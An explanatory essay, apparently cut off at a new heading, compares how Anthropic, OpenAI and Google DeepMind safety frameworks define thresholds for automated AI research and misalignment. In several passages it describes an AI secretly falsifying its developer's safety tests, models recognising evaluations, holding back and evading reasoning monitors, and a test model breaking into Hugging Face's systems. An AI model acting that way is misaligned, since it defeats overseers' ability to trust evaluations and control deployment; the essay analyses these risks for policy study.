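# How AI companies' safety frameworks define autonomy and misalignment risk by capability rather than by harm

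## What frontier safety frameworks are and two ways to define a danger level

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published set of rules for identifying when its most advanced ("frontier") models reach a dangerous level, and for responding when one does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, as do several of their competitors. The frameworks cover large-scale disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Other policies cover biased answers and bad medical advice.

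The core of a framework is a rule that if a model reaches a certain level, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. For example, before releasing a model that could walk a biology undergraduate through making a weapon, the company might have to add filters that block such requests and secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere). This kind of rule is appealing because a company can write it before it has the model, and people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on what to do if one does.

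A company can define a danger level by what a model can do or by the harm its use would cause, such as a certain number of deaths. For weapons, the two definitions are similar because the harm a weapon does is well known. They differ more for AI that automates AI research and for AI that works against the people in charge of it.

### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it hoped to offer an example that other companies might draw on. OpenAI followed three months later with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in which it credited Responsible Scaling Policies and presented the framework as a response to a gap in the study of catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

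Governments also encouraged companies to make safety commitments. In July 2023 the White House collected voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. OpenAI (2025) included its framework in its report on the promises it had made in Seoul and at the earlier summit at Bletchley. Because the companies acted voluntarily and separately, each chose its own categories and names for the levels, so comparing the frameworks requires matching up their terms.

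### The documents and their status

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has reached version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, after eight revisions. The biggest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, which altered what Anthropic commits to do when a model reaches a threshold. Under older versions, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The current version has a table that lists thresholds, Anthropic's own plans, and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more ambitious, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

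Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor with a "highly capable" model, or if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a convincing case that they have contained the risk. The policy defines a highly capable model as one past the threshold for automated AI research, so that threshold matters more than its place as one row among several would suggest.

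Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3 in September 2025 and version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. Its main unit is the Critical Capability Level, which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines as a level at which a model may pose heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low in a given use) before any external launch. For the advanced levels in AI research, it extends this review to large internal deployments. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.

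OpenAI's case is more complicated because it has two documents and is rewriting the older one. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each category has a level named High, for models that amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a level named Critical, for models that open a new route. A model at High needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model at Critical needs them during development too. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the safeguard sections mostly give no level of assurance and so commit OpenAI to little.

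OpenAI published the newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). It stated that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The newer framework has risk tiers for cyber offense, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. It has no separate tier for AI self-improvement, while manipulation and loss of control are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also cautions that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The company thus tracks an ability (self-improvement) in one document and something closer to an outcome (loss of control) in the other.

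On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There were also signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the company needs a broader approach that extends beyond the current framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates to 2023.

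No new version had appeared by early December 2026, and OpenAI was still using the old levels. The headings in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, still use High and Critical. A day later, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards at each stage from research to release. EconoTimes' summary of that account, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, does not mention a new framework.

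Astra is also an example of the conditional, because OpenAI's safeguards began when the company could not rule out the Critical level, weeks before it concluded that the model meets the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made public on August 7 that the company could not rule the level out. From that date OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and on August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met a stricter security standard. On September 1, the company concluded in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that the model meets the threshold.

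### The vocabulary

Discussions of these documents go wrong mostly because people use "risk" to mean several different things. To separate these meanings, suppose a hospital lets an AI agent maintain its databases.

A *capability* is what a model can do if it tries, or if someone makes it try. For example, a hospital's AI agent might be able to find and delete every backup of the patient records. A *propensity* is what a model tends to do. In tests where deleting backups is the quickest way to free disk space, the agent might delete them in three runs out of a thousand. A *usage condition* concerns how people deploy the model and how far they trust it. For example, the hospital might give the agent administrator rights and have nobody review its commands. Without those rights, the agent would have the same capability but would not meet the usage condition. Anthropic heads the first column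 of its table "Capability or usage threshold", so it is combining capabilities and usage conditions deliberately.

The *harm endpoint* is the damage in which a scenario ends, such as patients dying because doctors cannot see their drug allergies. *Severity* is how bad that endpoint is, so five hundred deaths are more severe than five. *Likelihood* is how probable the endpoint is over some period, such as one chance in two thousand per year. The simplest way to combine severity and likelihood is to multiply the number of deaths by the annual probability, which gives the expected deaths per year. This is crude, since many people think a small chance of an enormous disaster deserves extra weight.

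*Inherent risk* is the risk before anyone applies safeguards, such as the risk to a hospital if an AI agent can reach every copy of its records. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. If the hospital keeps a copy offline, the remaining danger is that the copy is out of date. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels concern inherent risk, since their definition sets mitigations aside. Anthropic's Risk Reports, published every three to six months, must discuss residual risk, the "leftover risk" after its mitigations.

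Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI still released the model, with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. This is consistent because "Critical" describes what the model could do, while the decision to release it also depends on a judgment about the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

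### One danger, written twice

Now take a danger from the misalignment side, where "misaligned" means that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend: an AI system sabotages its developer's safety tests. Developers already use their own models heavily in research, so a model could end up handling the tests that decide whether its successor is safe. As a capability threshold, the danger might read:

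> The model can falsify the results of its developer's safety tests without staff or monitoring software noticing.

As a harm threshold, it might read:

> Using the model inside the company creates more than a one-in-a-million chance per year that a dangerous successor is deployed because of falsified tests and kills at least a thousand people.

(Both wordings, and the numbers below, are invented for the illustration.)

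To apply the capability version, an evaluator builds a copy of the testing setup, gives the model the access that an ordinary internal agent has, and instructs it to make a dangerous model look safe. Reviewers who do not know which results are false then try to spot them. The evaluator repeats this many times and counts how often the model succeeds. Someone must decide what success rate amounts to "can", and whether the reviewers in the experiment are as careful and alert as the real ones. Whether a model can do this "without staff noticing" depends on the staff as well as the model, so the test partly measures the safeguards too.

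The model may also hold back during an evaluation. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Companies can also simply underestimate a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that got into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. These problems are serious, but each concerns one model in one experiment, and an evaluator can work on them.

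The harm version needs all of that and a good deal more. Roughly, the evaluator has to fill in

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds unnoticed}) \times P(\text{disaster follows})$$

where each factor assumes that the earlier ones have come true. The chance that the model tries is a propensity, and it has to hold for real work, where the model may behave differently than under test. The chance that it succeeds unnoticed comes from the capability experiment, adjusted for how the company really uses the model. Whether disaster follows depends on things outside the model altogether. Would a true result have stopped the release? Is the successor in fact dangerous? Would anyone catch the problem in time, and if not, how many people would die?

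For example, assume there is a 1 in 100 chance per year that the model attempts serious tampering, and a 1 in 10 chance that the attempt goes unnoticed. If sensible people's estimates of the last factor range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000, the product ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. The threshold of 1 in a million lies inside that range, so whether the risk is above or below it depends on a factor that nobody has an experiment to measure.

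The capability version has the opposite weakness. It assigns a model the same danger level whether the model runs the entire test suite or is never used on it, and whether a false result would lead to an embarrassing recall or to mass death.

Actual thresholds don't fit either definition exactly. Anthropic gives this type of sabotage as the near-term example under its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. That threshold combines usage conditions (reliance on the system and access to sensitive assets) with capabilities (a moderate capacity for autonomy and subterfuge). It includes harm only as higher odds of a later global catastrophe, and Anthropic doesn't specify which catastrophe or how much higher the odds. By contrast, a footnote to its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons sets the scale at events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The threshold for automated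 AI research depends largely on how much of the staff's work the models could take over and how fast progress goes, and its condition includes no harmful outcome.

The levels for AI research and misalignment may describe abilities rather than damage because nobody can put a value on the last factor in the arithmetic above. Another possible reason is that faster AI research could contribute to almost any disaster, so picking one would be arbitrary. Whether it matters that the levels leave out damage depends on what a company uses them for. If staff respond to a crossing only by looking more closely and adding protection, a level based on ability may be enough. But Anthropic's Risk Reports must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which requires a view of how bad the outcome would be.

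## How a harm scenario becomes a capability threshold

All three companies start from a threat model, which is an account of how a person or an AI system could use a model's abilities to cause a disaster. In principle, they work backward from the disaster to what the model would have to be able to do. This works for biological weapons, where the published threshold, or the text right next to it, still mentions the disaster. For AI research, the companies never quite specify a disaster to work backward from.

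### Google DeepMind's minimal set of capabilities

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit procedure. Staff first look for risks that could be severe, using internal and outside research and what they know about the model, including its propensities and the tools it can access. They have identified four domains so far: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for misalignment and machine learning research and development (ML R&D). Staff then write scenarios for each domain and analyze "the main foreseeable paths" by which a model could lead to severe harm. The Critical Capability Level is the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to take one of those paths.

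Suppose a small group has the money and motive to carry out a chemical attack but can't solve the problems that come up in the laboratory. A model that could solve those problems would make the attack possible, but one that could only recite a textbook the group already owns or write it a manifesto, however well written, would not. The minimal set of capabilities for this path is therefore laboratory troubleshooting to a certain standard.

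The set has to be minimal because Google DeepMind also deems a model's risk acceptable if the model is below every level. The company reasons that such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to a disaster. But if a path to disaster that nobody foresaw takes less skill, a model below every level could still be dangerous.

Google DeepMind's published CBRN and cyber levels don't list a minimal set of capabilities. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" (uplift is help beyond what they would otherwise have had) and the result is "additional expected harm at severe scale". The cyber level applies the same harm clause to help with high-impact cyberattacks. Evaluators have to work out which skills matter from the scenarios, which aren't in the framework. So although Google DeepMind calls these thresholds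 capability levels, they are largely harm thresholds.

The harm clause packs a lot into six words. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, as a footnote explains. "Expected" brings in probability. "At severe scale" could apply to two different things, and it matters which. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The additional expected harm is

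$$10{,}000 \times (0.002 - 0.001) = 10 \text{ deaths per year.}$$

Ten deaths a year probably isn't enough if the expected harm has to be severe, but the model crosses the threshold if the attack has to be severe. Google DeepMind doesn't settle which reading is right, though the second fits better with its lower, Tracked level for CBRN, which refers to attacks "that could result in significant but not severe harm". There, the size of the harm describes the attack.

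### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI decides which dangers to track before it sets any thresholds. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
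3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area would produce severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors, using tools such as those available in 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can head it off after the outcome has occurred.

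The company credits a framework from Meta as a partial source for the list.

Some grave dangers fail these criteria. Nuclear weapons can cause extreme harm, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its Research Categories, which are areas it studies without setting thresholds. One reason is that these capabilities are hard to measure, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and the company can't fully study the subject outside a classified setting. OpenAI removed persuasion altogether because it judged that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that society has to deal with many of the problems.

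In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected to both the exclusion of persuasion and the approach behind it. He suspects that persuasion was excluded for failing the fifth criterion, and he thinks it should have passed. If an AI is persuasive enough, its victims won't want to undo what it did, so the harm is irremediable in practice. He also considers it hopeless to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". The first version of the framework had a category for unknown unknowns, whereas OpenAI now revises the list when a new danger becomes known. The new approach has an advantage, since evaluators can't test for a danger nobody has named. But it is weak when a danger is new and nobody has worked out how to measure it, as with misalignment.

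Once a category qualifies, OpenAI develops a threat model, which its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, has to approve. The resulting table has separate columns for the capability threshold, the associated risk of severe harm, and the safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model is at High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making a known threat, meaning more help than they would get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The risk listed for that level is that terror attacks become more likely and more frequent. A model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat comparable to the most dangerous class of pathogens on the US government's list. The risk column for that level refers to "millions of deaths".

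The harm in the cyber rows is vaguer. At High, a model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, and the risk is that the balance between attackers and defenders may shift. At Critical, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and the risk is "catastrophe from unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems or OpenAI itself. Neither row has figures for deaths or dollars, so a reader has to take them from the definition of severe harm at the front of the document.

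OpenAI therefore defines its thresholds for weapons as abilities and puts the harm in the next column, so the harm is easily lost when OpenAI reuses the wording. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI turned the High and Critical thresholds for biology and cyberattacks into risk tiers, often word for word, but the column beside them now gives examples of what the model can do. Harm appears in the general definition of systemic risk, which includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Similarly, when OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, it described the level as an ability to find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

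### Anthropic's thresholds and the arguments beside them

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no procedure for choosing threat models, but it requires the company's Risk Reports to document the criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess. The policy lists thresholds in a table, each with the argument that a developer past that threshold should be able to make. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough, so it asks for a convincing case without prescribing how to make it.

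For weapons, the harm appears on both sides of the table. One threshold covers systems that significantly help people with an undergraduate-level technical background make and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The other covers novel weapons and is met if a team with, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of the few hundred best specialists in the world. In both cases, the developer should argue that using the model or stealing its weights won't make people significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The table has no row for cyberattacks, so biology is the only comparison that covers all three companies.

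Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is defined by research staffing and speed, not by harm. Anthropic thinks a developer whose models cross it should show that no outside user, even one backed by a powerful state, and no insider would become much more likely to cause catastrophic harm, and that the models are unlikely to cause it on their own. This is a sensible division, since the capability determines when the developer has to reason about harm. Its weakness is that the argument about harm is one of the industry recommendations, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow if other developers don't.

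### Four questions for each threshold

A complete harm scenario specifies an actor, an action, the resulting harm and its scale. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons includes all four. A well-funded team designs and releases a new weapon, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Google DeepMind's CBRN level includes an actor, a type of attack and a harm, but describes the scale as "severe" without giving a number. OpenAI's biology rows include all four elements when read with the risk column and the definition of severe harm.

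The thresholds for AI research and misalignment do much worse. The table below covers the wording of the thresholds, with useful surrounding text in brackets.

| Threshold | Who acts | What they do | What harm results | At what scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, ML R&D acceleration | Whoever uses the model to develop AI | Speed up AI progress substantially | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, ML R&D automation | The model | Does the work of any Google team that improves AI | None | None |
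| Google DeepMind, stealth and situational awareness | The model | Gets around basic oversight | Weaker human control | Not stated (for this tier, "significant but not severe") |
| OpenAI, self-improvement High | OpenAI's researchers | Work as if each had a skilled assistant | None (AI research may be starting to speed up) | None |
| OpenAI, self-improvement Critical | The model | Automates AI research | None (oversight may fall behind) | None |
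| OpenAI, loss of control tier 3 | The model | Works alone for long periods and evades monitoring | None | None |
| Anthropic, automated R&D | The models | Replace research staff, or speed up AI progress dramatically | None (threats may develop very quickly) | None |
| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | An AI system with a trusted position | Commits sabotage | Higher odds of a later catastrophe | Global |

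The three companies have similar concerns about AI research capabilities. Google DeepMind is concerned that these capabilities could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks" and calls them a cross-cutting factor in several pathways to severe harm. OpenAI's concern is that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight can handle. Anthropic expects that the other threats in its table, and more, could develop very quickly. None of the companies ties its AI research threshold to a specific disaster, such as an engineered pandemic. The harms at stake are those covered by the other thresholds, or ones that nobody has described yet.

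AI research skill is a particular problem for Google DeepMind's procedure, which identifies the minimal set of capabilities a model needs for a given path to harm. A model can help with a biological attack or a cyberattack without being good at AI research, so that skill isn't in the minimal set for either path. AI research brings the other capabilities sooner, and the procedure has no obvious place for that effect. For ML R&D, Google DeepMind in effect uses a different rule, setting the levels where these capabilities may make AI risks in general harder to manage.

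Google gives a nearly full scenario for the automation level, but as a reason for strong security. If someone with enough computing power had unrestricted access to a model at that level, they could soon reach much more powerful capabilities, which "could be catastrophic" without an effective defense. This scenario has an actor, an action and at least the outline of a harm, but it isn't part of the level's definition. A model would meet the definition even if its weights never left Google.

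On misalignment, the companies go further along the path from capability to harm. Google DeepMind stops at a model "significantly undermining human control", which is the loss of a safeguard more than a harm in itself, because it is what the model does next that could kill people. Anthropic's sabotage clause goes further, to the odds of a global catastrophe. OpenAI defines loss of control to include autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but it leaves these harms out of its tiers, which a model reaches by being skilled, autonomous and hard to monitor.

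### Four kinds of wording

Strictly, only some of these are capability thresholds, although people commonly describe them all that way, and the companies mostly do too.

Some thresholds describe only what a model can do. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are the clearest example, and Google DeepMind's automation level is another, apart from a condition about cost. An evaluator could in principle decide whether a model meets one of these thresholds by testing the model, without knowing how anyone uses it.

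Other thresholds depend on a model's effect on the pace of research. A model reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and this has substantially sped up progress. A highly capable model that the company never used wouldn't qualify, and one that it did use might not qualify if a shortage of chips held research back. A model can meet OpenAI's or Anthropic's top AI research threshold through either an ability or a faster pace of research. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is somewhere between a measure of ability and a measure of pace, since it concerns the model's impact on the company's researchers.

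Anthropic's misalignment threshold includes a condition on how a model is used, so the company could move a model below the threshold by removing its access to sensitive assets, without changing the model itself. This would be impossible if the threshold depended only on the model's abilities. The usage condition is an advantage here, because removing access is one of the best things a company can do about a system it doesn't trust.

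Finally, some thresholds combine an ability with a harm clause, including Google DeepMind's levels for weapons and manipulation and Anthropic's for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's misalignment threshold also belongs here because it has a clause about a later catastrophe. Google DeepMind's stealth level is a borderline case that fits only if weaker human control counts as a harm.

None of the three companies makes a harmful outcome part of its threshold for AI research. In other areas the wording varies, and the presence of a harm clause doesn't depend only on whether the threshold concerns weapons. OpenAI words its weapons thresholds as abilities, while Anthropic's misalignment threshold includes a catastrophe.

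### Does self-improvement meet OpenAI's own criteria?

Of the three, only OpenAI publishes a checklist that a category has to pass, which makes it possible to check AI self-improvement against it. In a note on what changed in version 2, OpenAI says it tracks self-improvement because it is a "distinct plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk". The risk it describes is a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track and could have severely harmful consequences that are hard to predict. The quoted phrase includes three of the five criteria. OpenAI addresses severity only by mentioning those consequences, and on measurement it says only that its evaluations for self-improvement are distinct from those for other kinds of autonomy.

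The category meets the severity criterion if one reads that criterion generously. OpenAI requires only a plausible threat model that would create severe harm, and an AI system that escapes control while rapidly improving itself could plausibly kill thousands of people. But OpenAI doesn't write that threat model down. Its risk column for High describes the need to have made progress on safety and security investments by then, which is a reason to set a milestone, not a harm. The column for Critical ends with risks to "maintaining human control of the AI system itself". OpenAI declined to track autonomous replication because the threat models weren't mature enough, and it's hard to see from the published text why this one is more mature.

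Measurability is the bigger problem. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that neither of the two indicators for Critical is measurable. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent, for which OpenAI provides no benchmark or method. The other is a sustained speedup in "generational" model improvements, but OpenAI doesn't define a generation, explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or specify how long "several months" is. The post adds that even the best-measured trend is very uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power needed for pre-training, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely.

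The critic proposes tying the threshold to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, and having an independent body decide whether it has been crossed. This would help with the vagueness but wouldn't fully satisfy OpenAI's criterion, which also requires that the capabilities closely track the potential for severe harm. In biology they plausibly do. OpenAI tests models on five stages of making a biological threat, from the idea to the release, and a model that helps more at each stage brings an attack closer. For AI research, the potential for harm also depends on how much research actually speeds up, what new capabilities result, and whether oversight keeps pace. A longer task length would reveal little about the last two.

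Self-improvement meets the severity criterion on a generous reading and doesn't clearly meet the measurability criterion. OpenAI should still track self-improvement. Under version 2, if a model reaches Critical in a Tracked Category, OpenAI must stop developing it further until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and a Research Category has no such level. This suggests that the criteria suit dangers that end in a recognizable attack, and that OpenAI made an exception for a danger it considered too important to leave out. That gives some support to thezvi's objection that a framework shouldn't be limited to threats its authors can already name and measure.

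OpenAI may change the five criteria when it rewrites the framework. It wants the new version to consider the settings in which its models run as well as what they can do. This suggests that usage conditions like Anthropic's could play a larger role, but the announcement doesn't mention the criteria or include any new thresholds.

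## Thresholds for automated AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. A company can look for it by testing whether its models could do its researchers' jobs, or by checking whether they are improving faster than before. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each use both kinds of test, but they set their thresholds at very different levels. Anthropic has reworded its thresholds four times since October 2024.

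### The current definitions

Anthropic's threshold applies to systems that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Its examples include energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, which suits current models and is easier to assess than the other fields. A model crosses the threshold if it passes either a substitution test or a speed test.

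To pass the substitution test, the models would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of 5. If those employees hypothetically cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would pass. The test concerns what the models could do, so they could pass it without anyone actually being replaced.

The speed test has more parts, and all of them have to hold:

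1. AI capabilities as a whole are improving twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or Anthropic expects them to.
2. The pace is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help, counting only stretches of at least three model generations.
3. Automated research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
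4. If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up even more.

An expected doubling in the pace of progress counts as well as an observed one, so Anthropic can declare the threshold crossed before the speedup happens. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic did this, basing its determination on the models it expects to build, not on the ones it has.

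A model reaches OpenAI's lower level, High, when it helps the company's researchers as much as if each of them had gained a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. Evaluators have to estimate this impact because they can't directly compare it with how the company worked in 2024. The forum commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the level low enough because models below it "aren't scary in this category".

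At the higher level, Critical, a model can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator, which should appear early, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is that the model has already brought about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and can keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in just four weeks.

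Google DeepMind also has two levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and this has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Google gives no figure for "substantially" and no dates for "historical". A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any team of Google researchers who work on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. "Any" presumably means every such team, since otherwise a model that could replace one small team with a narrow job would qualify.

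| Level | What the model replaces or speeds up | Compared with what | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution test | All of its research scientists and research engineers | What those people cost | Up to 5 times the cost |
| Anthropic, speed test | Progress in AI capabilities overall | The expected rate and the fastest past rate, both without significant AI help | 2 times |
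| OpenAI, High | The work of each OpenAI researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | One mid-career assistant each |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | Research scientists | Human ability | "Superhuman" |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | The time a model generation takes | 2024 | 5 times as fast, for "several months" |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress | "Historical rates" | No number |
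| Google DeepMind, automation | Any Google team that improves AI | What the team costs | Roughly equal cost |

Models that could do a team's entire job at four times the cost would satisfy Anthropic's cost condition and fail Google's. A model that failed Google's condition could later meet it without becoming more capable, if it became cheaper to run.

Google's acceleration level and OpenAI's lagging indicator are unusual because they base a danger level on something the company has already experienced. No company would wait to see whether its model had increased the number of chemical attacks. Google explains that for most dangers, it has to assume outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out what a model can do. For AI research, it doesn't expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than it does, so it may treat its own rate of progress as evidence alongside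 its test results.

### The arithmetic of faster progress

Progress in AI compounds, so doubling its speed does far more than double a year's gain. Anthropic illustrates this in a footnote with what it calls effective scaleup, which is the growth in computing power multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer gets out of each unit of computing power). If computing power and efficiency each grow 3x in a normal year, the effective scaleup is 9x. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so the scaleup becomes 9 × 9 = 81x rather than 18x.

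More generally, if the baseline is a scaleup of $b$ per year, a developer that runs at $k$ times the baseline speed for $t$ years gets

$$\text{scaleup} = b^{\,k t}.$$

OpenAI instead defines its Critical level by model generations, so comparing the two companies requires assuming that OpenAI's 2024 pace was also 9x a year. Under this simplification, which allows only a rough comparison, a fivefold speedup comes to $9^5$, or about 59,000x a year.

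| | Baseline | Anthropic's doubled rate | OpenAI's fivefold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over one year | 9x | 81x | about 59,000x |
| Over four months | about 2x | about 4x | about 39x |

The four-month row is the fairer comparison because OpenAI's definition requires the fivefold speed only for "several months" and doesn't imply that anyone could sustain it for a year. Four months at that speed still equals 20 months of ordinary progress, or a little over four times the progress from o1 to o3.

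The table has no column for Google DeepMind's acceleration level because the level doesn't put a number on "substantially." If it meant 1.5 times as fast, the yearly figure on the same baseline would be 27x, and if it meant twice as fast, 81x. The level also doesn't specify which years count as "historical rates." If they include recent years in which AI was already helping, the threshold rises as AI speeds up progress, and a gradual acceleration might never look substantial compared with the year before.

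Anthropic's numbers also depend heavily on the baseline. The 9x is only an example. In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, Anthropic estimated a rate of about 35x a year for 2018 to 2024. It multiplied 4.2x from more computing power, 2.8x from more efficient algorithms, and 3x from improvements that developers make after the main training run. It called the 3x an informal estimate. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of progress into one, or 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000x.

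If effective computing power grew 81x in a year, progress would be twice as fast as normal on the 9x baseline and about a quarter faster on the 35x baseline. The baselines differ mostly in whether they count gains made after the main training run, the factor Anthropic was least sure of.

### Why doubling researchers' output doesn't double progress

In the same footnote, Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity, because "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress", but it doesn't explain why.

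One limit on how much AI can speed up a lab is the time spent waiting for experiments. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which people spend five thinking and writing code and five waiting for experiments. An AI assistant that doubles the researchers' speed cuts the project to seven and a half weeks, so the lab completes only a third more projects. Even infinitely fast researchers would only double the lab's speed, since the experiments still take five weeks. Faster researchers alone could reach OpenAI's fivefold speedup only if waiting took up no more than two of the original ten weeks. Better researchers might also reduce the waiting by finding smaller experiments that answer the same question.

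The other reason is that much of the progress comes from buying more chips, and an AI research assistant doesn't make chips arrive faster. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still grows 3x a year, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 27x instead of 3x to reach 81x. That is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year, so the research has to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. For OpenAI's fivefold speed, the research would have to go nine times as fast.

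A threshold for doubled productivity would therefore be reached much earlier, possibly years earlier, than one for doubled progress. The figures that companies publish mostly measure inputs. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Even if the agents' work were as good as the staff's, this would mean about four times as much research labor, and progress would rise by less than that. OpenAI also concluded that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The definition does not include how much the system speeds up research.

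Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide up their computing power. These measures would be useful, and two of them bear on safety more directly than speed does. But readers couldn't tell from them whether a company had met Anthropic's own speed test.

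### How Anthropic's wording changed

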